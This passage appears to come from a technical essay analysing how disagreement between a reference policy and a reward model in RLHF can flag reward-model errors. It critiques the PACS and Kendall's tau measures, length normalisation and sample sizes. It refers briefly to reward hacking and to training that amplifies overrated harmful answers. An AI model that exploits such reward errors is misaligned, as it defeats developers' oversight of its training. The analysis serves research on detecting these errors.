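UARM led on all three datasets, though only narrowly on the first two. On PKU-SafeRLHF it also cut the mean squared error from 0.042 to 0.013. Each method fits its own predictor and chooses its own half of the data, so the gains could come from better uncertainty estimates, better predictions, or both.

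Pan and colleagues also claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their reported experiments test prediction on fixed datasets, and they leave broader tests in online RLHF to future work. UARM's intervals cover individual ratings, so they widen where raters disagree as well as where data are scarce. UARM would therefore give less weight to a response that divides people, even if its average score is accurate. The 90% guarantee also requires new responses to come from the same distribution as the examples set aside, but RLHF changes the distribution of responses with every update. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during policy training could undermine the guarantee.

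## What it means for a policy and a reward model to disagree

Reward models trained on the same labels can share an error, and the spread of their scores then doesn't reveal it. The reference policy might help detect the error, since it was trained on other text and for another purpose. But it isn't obvious that the policy and a reward model can disagree at all. The policy outputs how probable a response is, the reward model outputs a score for how good it is, and a response can be both improbable and good.

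Policy–reward disagreement is a mismatch between the probabilities the reference policy assigns to the responses to a prompt and the scores the reward model gives them. In the simplest case, the policy gives the first of two responses a higher probability, and the reward model gives the second a higher score. This compares only orderings, so the arbitrary zero point of the rewards doesn't matter. Liu and colleagues instead put a response's reward and its log-probability on a common scale and subtract one from the other, which makes sense only if there is some reason for the two numbers to match.

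### The missing reference policy

Their reason is what they call a well-known observation about RLHF, that the optimal policy $\pi_r$ for a reward function $r$ satisfies

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\propto e^{r(x,y)}.$$

If that were right, a response's log-probability under the optimal policy would equal its reward plus a constant. A gap between the reward and the reference policy's log-probability would then indicate how far the reference policy is from optimal.

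The formula doesn't fit the objective that Liu and colleagues themselves state, which includes the KL penalty. The optimum derived earlier for that objective also contains the reference policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

They cite Rafailov and colleagues for the short formula, but that paper gives this longer one. They also cite a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal, which *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits with a proof of the KL-constrained solution. The longer formula requires only that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference policy gives every response some probability, the two conditions in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). The short formula holds for every reward only if the reference policy gives every response the same probability and $\beta=1$.

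The difference can be large. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ gives B a probability of 0.45, but the short formula gives 0.88 because it ignores the reference policy's preference for A.

The short formula is correct in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which has no reference policy and adds a bonus for spreading probability widely. There, as *LC-ERD* (2026) notes, the optimal policy is a Boltzmann distribution, meaning that probability is proportional to an exponential of the reward. The entropy bonus is mathematically equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform policy, so using the short formula amounts to assuming a uniform reference. A uniform policy gives all responses the same log-probability, so it cannot agree or disagree with a reward model.

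The missing $\beta$ is harmless, because a common scale for rewards and log-probabilities removes it. The missing $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is not. Setting $\beta=1$ and rearranging the correct formula gives

$$r-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=\log\pi^*-2\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\log Z(x).$$

Under the short formula, the left-hand side would equal, up to a constant, the change that training makes to the response's log-probability, $\log\pi^*-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. But the reward alone gives that change, so subtracting $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ counts the reference policy twice.

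So a high reward for an improbable response is consistent with the RLHF objective. Optimal training multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarded responses by the same factor, even if one was far less probable before training. Suppose the reference policy refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.001, and the reward model scores the refusal 3 points above every alternative. At $\beta=0.5$, the odds of a refusal rise by a factor of $e^6$, or about 403, and its probability becomes 0.29, which is the kind of change developers use RLHF to make.

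The result is the same if the reward model wrongly gives a harmful answer a high score. *RLHF Deciphered* argues more generally that giving high probability to highly rewarded outputs helps in familiar contexts but can do harm in unfamiliar ones, where the reward may be wrong. Neither the objective nor the disagreement itself shows which situation applies.

### Other grounds for the comparison

One can also read $e^{r}$ as a definition, without claiming anything about the result of training. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* defines an "alignment distribution" from the reward alone and keeps it separate from the reference model. Comparing the two distributions is legitimate, but it gives no reason to expect them to match or to worry when they don't.

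Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, supply a possible reason. They claim to prove that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, equivalent to one that inverse reinforcement learning would recover. (Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for the rewards that would explain it.) The proof treats the model's raw output for each token as the value of choosing that token, including the value of whatever follows. If $V_j$ is the value of the situation after $j$ tokens, the reward for token $j$ is its log-probability plus $V_{j-1}-V_j$. Over a whole response of $m$ tokens the values cancel in pairs:

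$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[\log\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})+V_{j-1}-V_j\big]=\log\pi(y\mid x)+V_0,$$

taking the value after the last token as zero. $V_0$ depends only on the prompt. For responses to the same prompt, log-probability would therefore itself be a reward, and comparing it with a reward model's score would compare like with like.

This is the best defence of the comparison, but, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, the proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. This strong assumption is tolerable for a policy fine-tuned on carefully checked answers, but hard to accept for one trained on text from the open web, where the recovered reward would favour writing what people on the web tend to write.

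An older, less formal argument is also made, that probable text under a model of human writing should read like human writing and so be good. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, trace how researchers qualified it. In the qualified version, quality rises with probability only up to a point, near the typical information content of human text, and then falls. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) likewise reports that quality drops at both ends of the probability range, and that human writing is not at the most probable end.

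Tan and colleagues then measured the relationship in a chat model trained by RLHF from Llama 2 7B. They generated 50,000 responses, using 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, and recorded each response's reward and its log-probability under the model before RLHF. Across single responses, the rank correlation between the two was +0.38. But when they resampled the responses into large collections and compared average reward with average log-probability, the correlation was −0.93.

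The reversal occurs because the reference log-probability and the scaled reward add at the optimum. In a large sample from the trained policy, the average of this sum hardly varies, so a higher average for one part means a lower average for the other. The figure of −0.93 comes from a single family of models and collections built on only 25 sampling settings, so its exact size shouldn't carry much weight. Still, the same policy and reward model agreed mildly on single responses and disagreed strongly on averages over collections. A claim that two models disagree therefore has to specify whether it concerns single responses or averages. For finding reward errors, the useful comparison is across single responses to one prompt.

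Some of the agreement at that level may come from the human raters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour familiar text, and write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness and $\epsilon$ is noise. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct and tested whether helpfulness ratings still rose with log-probability per token. They did: $\alpha$ came out at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the reference model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Equal correctness isn't equal quality, so part of this could reflect a fair preference for clearer writing.

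Taken literally, the equation gives disagreement the opposite meaning to the one Liu and colleagues have in mind. Subtracting $\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from the reward leaves $r_{\mathrm{true}}$, so if two responses have equal rewards, the less probable one is more useful because familiarity contributed less to its score. This holds only if the reward model has no other errors, and a developer doesn't know whether that is the case.

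### Wording, length and fluent falsehoods

A correct answer can be improbable simply because of its phrasing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking GPT-3 which North American nation has the most people. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada". A reward model that scored "U.S. of A." as correct would disagree with GPT-3 here, even though both models have the relevant fact.

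Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to different wordings competing for a fixed amount of probability. A policy might give 60% of its probability to twelve equally likely wordings of the right answer and 40% to two equally likely wordings of a wrong one. Each right wording then has a probability of 5%, and each wrong wording 20%. A reward model that scores every right wording above every wrong one disagrees with the policy on all 24 right-wrong pairs, even though both models favour the right answer.

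The effect is large enough to hide what a model knows. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the largest GPT-3 model scored 33.2% when Holtzman and colleagues picked the most probable option. When they divided each option's probability by its probability after a generic lead-in without the question, the score rose to 58.0%. But the same correction lowered the score on the easier ARC questions from 73.5% to 63.3%.

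*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings can't change a model's choice if the total probability on strings outside the listed options is smaller than the gap in probability between the top two options. This condition can hold for one-word answers, but it practically never holds for responses of several paragraphs, because almost all the probability lies on other strings.

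Length creates a similar problem, because a response's log-probability falls with every token. A 200-token response with an average log-probability of −1.2 per token totals −240, while a 300-token response with an average of −1.0 totals −300. The longer response is therefore less probable overall, even though the policy gives its tokens higher probability on average. If the reward model scores the longer response higher, it disagrees with the policy when responses are compared by total log-probability but agrees when they are compared by average. Reward models may well favor longer responses, since *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that people are slightly more likely to choose them.

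Liu and colleagues use the total log-probability, which is also the quantity in the RLHF objective. Averaging per token isn't a clear improvement. Holtzman and colleagues tested it on the largest GPT-3 model using HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the right continuation of a passage, and the easier ARC questions. Averaging raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on ARC.

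The reference policy and the reward model may both favor a fluent falsehood. A widespread misconception is probable under the reference policy because many people have written it down. If the reward model has learned that the claim is false, it gives the claim a low score, and the disagreement is useful. But if the comparisons never covered the subject, or the annotators held the same misconception, the reward model may give it a high score. Liu and colleagues regard agreement as low-risk because they assume a strong base model, such as GPT-4. Without that assumption, agreement can mean that both models have learned the same mistake.

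### Two directions and four types

A response can be improbable under the reference policy but highly rewarded, or probable but poorly rewarded. RLHF makes the first kind more likely and the second less likely. If the high reward is wrong, the trained model picks up a bad response that it used to give rarely, and if the low reward is wrong, it loses a good one that it used to give often. A low reward for a probable response is sometimes clearly right, however. Holtzman and colleagues note that language models often give high probability to generic answers such as "I don't know".

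Liu and colleagues classify disagreements by these two directions and by whether the topic was in the models' training data. Their examples come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset that sorts harmful content into 19 categories. They fine-tuned the base policy on 7 categories and the reward model on 8, with one in common.

| Type | Base probability | Proxy reward | Topic in training | Response | Their interpretation |
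|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | High | Reward model only | Safe | Complementary knowledge |
| 2 | Low | High | Neither model | Harmful | Shared ignorance |
| 3 | High | Low | Reward model only | Harmful | Complementary knowledge |
| 4 | High | Low | Neither model | Safe | Shared ignorance |

Complementary knowledge means that the two models disagree because one has learned something relevant that the other has not. Shared ignorance means that neither has learned enough to judge the response. Liu and colleagues use both terms slightly differently. They describe complementary knowledge only as the reward model correcting the policy. Their abstract defines shared ignorance as a lack of knowledge in both models, but their fuller explanation includes deficiencies in "either or both".

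The four types leave out categories that were only in the policy's training. If the common category is one of the reward model's 8, then 7 categories were in the reward model's training alone, 5 were in neither model's, and 6 were in the policy's alone. On those 6, the policy is most likely to be right and the reward model wrong, so they are where one would most hope for a disagreement to expose a reward error. The broad definition would count such a case as shared ignorance, even though the policy had the knowledge.

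If one of two responses is truly better and the models rank them in opposite orders, one of the models is right, so shared ignorance can't mean that both are wrong about a particular pair, either. In the second type, the policy gives the harmful response a low probability, as desired. Liu and colleagues add that this may be for unrelated reasons, and they could be right. But to call it ignorance, one would have to show that the policy does no better than chance across many responses on the topic.

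In the published examples, the two "low" log-probabilities are below −410 and the two "high" ones are above −290. All four responses are roughly 80 to 100 words long, so length doesn't explain the difference. But they answer four different prompts, and the raw figures don't show whether each response was improbable compared with other answers to its own prompt. The label "safe" is also debatable for the first type, whose example advises against violence but suggests caution about anything that might bring further contact with the police.

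Sorting a new disagreement into one of these types requires judging whether the response is harmful and having a record of each model's training data. That record is an imperfect guide because both models were trained on a great deal of general text before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that complementary knowledge and shared ignorance are hard to tell apart in practice, and recommend treating every strong conflict as a candidate for human review.

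### Disagreement within ensembles, with people, and after training

The members of a reward-model ensemble all estimate the same quantity, so if two of them predict different preference probabilities for the same pair, at least one is wrong. A reference policy and a reward model can disagree while both are right, as in the "U.S. of A." example, so their disagreement is weaker evidence of error. But it may help detect mistakes that every member of the ensemble makes.

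A reward model can also disagree with people. This disagreement is much closer to what a developer wants to know, but measuring it requires human judgements. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs in which one response exaggerated a feature such as length, and found that the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, found a similar rate on ordinary responses. They had two policies of different quality answer 1,000 instructions, and asked both people and a reward model to choose between the answers. The choices differed in roughly 35 to 40% of cases. Lu and colleagues call this a discrepancy between the reward model and the policy, although what they counted was the reward model's departures from human judgement. Their automatic measure, SEAM, adds up the reward model's misjudgements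 of a set of responses and weights each by its probability under the policy:

$$\mathrm{SEAM}(x)=\sum_i \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\,\epsilon(y_i),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the misjudgement. To know that a misjudgement has occurred, they use pairs in which one answer is worse by construction, for instance because GPT-4 wrote it to be worse. An improbable response that the reward model badly overrates adds little to this sum, but for Liu and colleagues it is a textbook conflict.

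The trained policy's departure from the reference policy is also different from the disagreement between the reference policy and the reward model. Before training starts, the two policies are identical, so the departure is zero for every response, but the reference policy and the reward model may already disagree sharply. At the optimum, the departure depends only on the reward. Suppose two responses both have a reward of 2, the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.01, and all other responses have a reward of 0. With $\beta=1$, training multiplies both probabilities by about 2.5, to 0.74 and 0.025. The implicit reward, which measures the departure, is 0.91 for both, so it doesn't distinguish the response that the reference policy often gave from the one it hardly ever gave.

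## Measuring disagreement for one response and one prompt

To find disputed responses, a developer needs a measure of disagreement for each one. A response's reward and its log-probability under the reference policy differ too much in size for simple subtraction to work. Liu and colleagues give the example of a response that advises against violence, with a reward of 3.48 and a log-probability of −462. The difference is 465, and it would still be 459 if the reward were −3.48, so the raw difference depends almost entirely on the reference policy.

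### A score for one response

Liu and colleagues therefore standardise both quantities first. For each prompt, they sample $N$ responses from the reference policy. As in GRPO, they subtract the sample's mean reward from each reward and divide by the standard deviation, and they treat the log-probabilities the same way. The Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS) is the absolute difference between the two results:

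$$\mathrm{PACS}(x,y)=\left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}-\frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|.$$

If a response's reward is one standard deviation above the average for its prompt and its log-probability is one standard deviation below, its PACS is 2. Their main experiments use $N=8$ responses per prompt, but four are enough for an example.

| Response | Log-probability | Reward | Standardised log-probability | Standardised reward | PACS |
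|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | 1 | 1.34 | −1.07 | 2.41 |
| B | −50 | 2 | 0.45 | −0.53 | 0.98 |
| C | −60 | 3 | −0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| D | −70 | 6 | −1.34 | 1.60 | 2.95 |

(The standard deviations here divide by $N$. Some software divides by $N-1$ by default, which would make every score 13% smaller in this example and 6% smaller with eight responses.)

D has the highest PACS because it is the least probable response and has the highest reward. A also scores high, but for the opposite reason. RLHF would tend to make D more likely and A less likely, but PACS does not show this difference because it is an absolute value. A developer who mainly worries about overrated responses should keep the sign, which gives D +2.95 and A −2.41.

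A response's PACS also depends on the other responses in the sample. C has the second-highest reward and the second-lowest probability, yet its PACS is only 0.45, because D's reward of 6 raises the average to C's reward. If D's reward were 4 and C were unchanged, C's PACS would be 0.89.

Standardising rewards within each prompt removes any arbitrary offset, but measures that pool prompts don't remove it. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of +0.38 between reward and log-probability after pooling responses to 1,000 prompts, so some of that correlation may reflect differences between prompts.

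### One number for the whole prompt

For the prompt as a whole, Liu and colleagues use Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation. It compares every pair of responses and counts the pairs that the policy and the reward model put in the same order ($n_c$) and in opposite orders ($n_d$):

$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. In the example above, the two models order all six pairs differently, so tau is −1. Liu and colleagues call this measure "K-T Distance", although a higher value means more agreement. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.4 means the models order 70% of pairs the same way.

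Tau can be well below 1 even when two models answer the same question. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored how well responses would please a user whose wishes the prompt described in one sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same responses, and tau between the two sets of scores was 0.438. On a more concrete rating, tau between Claude and GPT-4.1 mini was 0.745. These comparisons ranked responses from 11 models together, so they are only a rough guide to tau for eight responses to one prompt. Still, vague criteria alone could keep tau near 0.4.

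PACS and tau look complementary, and Liu and colleagues present them that way. But averaging PACS over a prompt gives a number that largely repeats what tau measures. Write $a_i$ for the standardised reward of response $i$ and $b_i$ for its standardised log-probability. Each has a mean of zero and a mean square of one, and the mean of their products is the ordinary correlation $\rho$ between reward and log-probability. Therefore

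$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-b_i)^2=1+1-2\rho=2(1-\rho).$$

The root mean square of PACS over a prompt's responses is thus $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, whatever the distribution. In the example, $\rho$ is −0.96 and the root mean square is 1.98. The mean, 1.70, also depends on the shape of the distribution but cannot exceed the root mean square. If the rewards and log-probabilities are jointly Gaussian, the mean is $2\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\pi}$ and tau is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$, so the mean and tau determine each other.

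| Correlation $\rho$ | Tau (Gaussian) | Root mean square of PACS | Mean PACS (Gaussian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| −0.5 | −0.33 | 1.73 | 1.38 |
| −1 | −1 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

Liu and colleagues first select prompts by tau, then use mean PACS to choose which of them receive human feedback. They try cut-offs of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 on the safety task, and 1, 1.2 and 1.5 on the helpfulness task. A mean above 1.4 requires a correlation below 0.02 for any distribution, and below −0.54 for a Gaussian one. With Gaussian values, the mean could not exceed 1.6 even at a correlation of −1. Samples of eight are never exactly Gaussian, so some prompts do exceed 1.6. For example, eight evenly spaced values in opposite orders give a mean of 1.75. But any prompt that exceeds 1.6 must have a negative correlation, and a low tau would usually have identified it already.

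The identity also makes some published figures hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues report both measures between each trained policy and the gold reward, averaged over the test set. For ordinary PPO on the helpfulness task, mean PACS is 1.85 and tau is +0.27. By the identity, that PACS requires an average correlation below −0.71, which would be very surprising alongside a positive tau. For one policy on the safety task, mean PACS is 0.0003. The standardised rewards and log-probabilities would then have to be almost identical, so tau should be near 1, but the reported value is 0.0019. Perhaps these averages were not calculated with the published formula. For example, if the absolute value was left out, the differences for every prompt would average exactly zero.

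### How an average hides an outlier

Reward optimisation pushes a policy towards responses with exceptionally high rewards, so a developer would especially want to find a single improbable response with a very high reward. Averaging over all the responses to a prompt can hide it. Suppose seven of eight responses have the same reward and the same log-probability, and the eighth has a higher reward and a lower log-probability. The size of these differences doesn't affect the standardised values, because standardising removes the scale.

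The eighth response has a PACS of $2\sqrt7$, or 5.29, the highest score possible among eight responses. The other seven have 0.76 each. The mean is 1.32, below every cut-off on the safety task, so a developer who selects prompts by mean PACS would miss this extreme conflict. If instead four of the eight responses had high probability and low reward, and the other four had low probability and high reward, with no variation within either group, all eight would have a PACS of 2. The prompt would then pass every cut-off, even though no response scores higher than the others.

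Tau misses the outlier too. The two models disagree on the seven pairs that include the eighth response, and the other 21 pairs are ties, so tau is −7/28, or −0.25. A variant called tau-b corrects for ties and would give −1. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses tau-b to compare people's preferences with the ordering that a reward function implies. But scores are rarely equal in practice. If the seven ordinary responses had very slightly different scores and both models ranked them in the same order, the models would agree on 21 pairs and disagree on seven. Tau would then be +0.5 with or without the correction, and the models would appear to mostly agree on the prompt.

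Selecting prompts by their highest PACS instead of their mean would find the outlier, but maximum scores are noisy. Even if reward and log-probability were unrelated, most prompts with eight responses would contain at least one with a PACS above 2.

### Eight samples from the reference policy

Tau is also imprecise when it is computed from only eight responses. If the policy's and the reward model's rankings were unrelated, tau would vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.29, and about 5.4% of prompts would have a tau of −0.5 or lower. A developer who sends the prompts with the lowest tau for review would therefore collect many whose apparent conflict is due to chance. Halving the standard deviation takes about 25 responses per prompt.

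Disagreement across a whole dataset is easier to measure. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, considers how often a model's scores order a random pair the same way as a reference preference, which could come from people or a reward model. By a standard inequality, 185 independent pairs are enough to estimate this rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, and 738 pairs are enough for 5 points. The 28 pairs formed from eight responses aren't independent, because each response appears in seven of them, but one pair from each of 738 prompts would be enough. A developer could then know fairly precisely how often the two models disagree overall but have only a vague idea of which prompts they disagree on.

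More samples would not help much with responses that the reference policy almost never gives. In the earlier RLHF example, training raised the probability of a refusal from 0.001 under the reference policy to 0.29. Eight samples per prompt would include such a refusal for only 0.8% of similar prompts, and a developer would need about 3,000 samples per prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The same arithmetic applies to a harmful answer that the reward model overrates. Sampling from the reference policy can therefore easily miss responses that training will make common.

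The PACS formula applies to responses from any source, because the reference policy can compute a log-probability for any text. One could score responses from later versions of the policy, but this would find problems only after training had begun to produce them. One could also sample at a higher temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. This changes the mean and standard deviation that PACS uses, and may change the conclusions. Tan and colleagues found that raising the temperature of an RLHF-trained chat model lowered the average reference log-probability of its responses and raised their average reward.

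### Equal scores with unequal consequences

Because PACS ignores scale, a trivial difference in reward can look as serious as a large one. If the rewards in the first example were 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.06 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 6, all four PACS values would stay the same. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted rate at which people prefer D to A would fall from 99.3% to 51.2%.

PACS is 2.95 for D whether D leads A by the original 5 units of reward or by 0.05, but only the larger lead would change what the model usually writes. The reference policy makes D 30 nats less probable than A. At $\beta=0.1$, a lead of 5 raises D's log-probability relative to A by 50 nats, so the optimal policy makes D 20 nats more probable than A. A lead of 0.05 raises it by only 0.5 nats, so D remains 29.5 nats less probable.

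With two responses, PACS is always 0 or 2, because standardising turns any two different numbers into +1 and −1. With more responses it is less crude, but it can still magnify small errors in the reward model into apparent conflicts when all the responses are about equally good. A developer could reduce this problem by excluding prompts whose rewards hardly vary, or by reporting the original reward gap next to each score.

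Li distinguishes the sign of a score difference, which shows only which response scores higher, from its size. On the original scale, a few pairs can have extremely large differences in log-probability, particularly when their responses differ in length or contain rare tokens, and these pairs can dominate an average. The number of pairs needed for a given precision grows with the square of the range of possible differences. Li suggests limiting extreme values or reporting the whole distribution instead of only its mean.

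### Averaging over tokens

Length alone could explain the conflict in the first example. If every token in responses A to D has a log-probability of −1, and the responses contain 40, 50, 60 and 70 tokens, a tau of −1 shows only that the reward model prefers longer answers. *REFA* (2024) describes a similar problem in preference training, where a model can raise a response's probability by making it very short, without improving the individual tokens.

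Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens can turn disagreement into agreement, as in the earlier comparison of a 200-token and a 300-token response. For a whole prompt the reversal can be complete, as it is if the same four responses have 40, 55, 75 and 100 tokens:

| Response | Total log-probability | Tokens | Average per token | Reward | PACS from total | PACS from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
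| A | −40 | 40 | −1.00 | 1 | 2.41 | 0.24 |
| B | −50 | 55 | −0.91 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| C | −60 | 75 | −0.80 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| D | −70 | 100 | −0.70 | 6 | 2.95 | 0.25 |

Mean PACS falls from 1.70 to 0.25, and tau changes from −1 to +1.

Normalisation also makes a difference on real data. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often language models gave the higher probability to the response people had preferred in a pair. They tested four preference-trained models, including chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. On the AlpacaFarm validation data, the preferred response had the higher total log-probability in 40 to 42% of pairs, which is below chance. It had the higher average log-probability per token in 53 to 54% of pairs. Preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total log-probability.

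Chen and colleagues found that ten models without preference training also ranked responses poorly on most datasets, even though many had probably trained on the preferred responses. This affects how much disagreement should count as unusual. A reward model that matched every human choice in the AlpacaFarm data would disagree with the four chat models on about 59% of pairs when one compares totals, and on about 46% when one compares averages. A developer who treated every disagreement as a possible reward error would review about half the data and find no errors.

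Averaging per token is not neutral either, because the average no longer corresponds to the policy's actual preference between two responses. Chen and colleagues add that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities, so a ranking by average may mean little in practice. The choice of length unit also matters, as *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found in tests on multiple-choice questions. Dividing by the number of characters often ranked the options better than dividing by the number of tokens, though the token average did better for some fine-tuned models.

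Averaging can also dilute the evidence of a mistake. A 200-token answer might be fluent except for one wrong date, a token to which the reference policy gives a probability of 0.001. That token lowers the total log-probability by 6.9 nats but the average by only 0.035. The total isn't a reliable guide either, because seven additional ordinary tokens, each with a log-probability of −1, would lower it by about as much.

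*RLPR* (2025), which uses a model's probabilities for the tokens of a known correct answer as a training reward, makes the opposite choice. It compares token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The products differ by a factor of five because of the first token alone. *RLPR* instead averages the probabilities, without taking logarithms, which gives 0.54 and 0.55. This makes sense when an unlikely token is probably an unusual wording of a correct answer. A developer looking for errors in unverified answers can't assume that, because the unlikely token may be the error. Comparing only responses of similar length would avoid some of these problems but would require more samples.

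### Comparing margins after preference training

PACS and tau compare the reward model with the reference policy before RLHF begins. Another approach gives a policy some preference training and compares the resulting change in its probabilities with the reward model's scores. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, the external margin is the difference between their rewards, and the implicit margin is the difference between their implicit rewards (without the factor $\beta$, which only changes the scale):

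$$m_{\mathrm{ex}}=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),\qquad m_{\mathrm{im}}=\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

If $\pi$ were the exact optimum for the reward $r$, then $\beta m_{\mathrm{im}}$ would equal $m_{\mathrm{ex}}$ for every pair. The two margins therefore share a scale without standardising, which neither PACS nor tau provides. Much of the effect of length also cancels, because both policies give longer responses lower log-probabilities. However, a change of only 0.01 nats per token still adds up to 3 nats over 300 tokens.

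The margins can agree even where PACS is high. Suppose preference training changes A's log-probability from −40 to −42 and D's from −70 to −69. D's implicit margin over A is $1-(-2)=3$, and its external margin is $6-1=5$, so both favour D. A's log-probability under the trained policy is still 27 nats higher than D's. Chen and colleagues similarly note that DPO can raise the preferred response's probability relative to the other response's and still leave it less probable. They consider the final probabilities more important in practice because users receive samples from the policy.

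In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared the two margins on existing preference datasets. The external margins came from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, which at the time ranked first on RewardBench among models of its size. For the implicit margins, they used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model as the reference and trained a copy of it with DPO on 2,000 randomly selected pairs.

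On UltraFeedback, they describe the correlation as "notably weak". Pairs with high positive implicit margins had widely varying external margins, including strongly negative ones, and vice versa. The correlation was minimal on all four datasets they examined, which included summaries and dialogues. They show scatter plots but give no coefficient, so one can't compare the result with Tan and colleagues' +0.38 or convert it into a tau.

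The weak correlation doesn't show that policies fail to follow their reward models. The DPO policy was trained on only 2,000 pairs and never on the Skywork scores, so there was no reason to expect $\beta m_{\mathrm{im}}$ to equal $m_{\mathrm{ex}}$. Many margins of both kinds were also close to zero, where a small error can change which response is preferred. Deng and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of margin capture different preference patterns and that a reliable estimate should combine them.

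Implicit margins from Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, by contrast, were strongly correlated. This could mean that implicit margins are a stable measure, but it could also mean that models from one family share errors, as the members of a reward-model ensemble do. Deng and colleagues also compared two reward models, with no policy involved. They took pairs to which one strong reward model gave a wide margin and scored them with a second that did about equally well on RewardBench. The second model's preference was often ambiguous. Two ordinary reward models can thus differ considerably on the same pairs, so the weak correlation between implicit and external margins may have little to do with the implicit margins coming from a policy.

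## Whether disagreement shows ignorance

Liu and colleagues argue that people or some other outside judge should review the prompts on which the reference policy and the reward model disagree most. They reason that disagreement means at least one model is wrong, and often that neither has the knowledge to judge, which more training on the same reward can't fix. They consider agreement low-risk when the reference policy is strong, because the reward then only reinforces behaviour that was already trustworthy.

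Parts of this argument could be wrong without undermining the proposal. A disagreement is still worth reviewing if the reward model is wrong and the policy happens to be right.

### Counting errors on a two-way choice

The claim that one model must be wrong is most plausible when comparing two responses, one of which is truly better. If we treat the more probable response as the policy's choice and the reward model prefers the other, the two models can't both be right. But a log-probability isn't a judgement of quality, since it also depends on length and wording. We can still count errors if we call every misranking an error, whatever caused it.

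Exactly one model is then right in every disagreement, and a mistake that both models make shows up as agreement. Let $e_\pi$ be the share of pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, $e_r$ the share that the reward model ranks wrongly, and $b$ the share that both rank wrongly. The reward model alone is wrong on $e_r-b$ of the pairs and the policy alone on $e_\pi-b$, so

$$P(\text{reward wrong}\mid\text{disagree})=\frac{e_r-b}{e_r+e_\pi-2b},\qquad P(\text{reward wrong}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{b}{1-e_r-e_\pi+2b}.$$

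Suppose the policy is right on 70% of pairs and the reward model on 75%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 7.5% of pairs. The table compares this with a case where both are wrong on 20%.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 7.5% | 20% |
| Models disagree | 40% | 15% |
| Reward model wrong when they disagree | 44% | 33% |
| Reward model wrong when they agree | 12.5% | 24% |
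| Share of reward errors that disagreement catches | 70% | 20% |

A reviewer would find about 25 reward errors in 100 random pairs, compared with 44 in 100 disagreements in the independent case and 33 in the shared case. Disagreement therefore remains a warning sign when most errors are shared, but four-fifths of the reward model's errors are then in pairs where it agrees with the reference policy. Disagreements would be no more likely than random pairs to contain reward errors only if both models were wrong on at least 22.5% of all pairs, which is nine-tenths of the reward model's errors.

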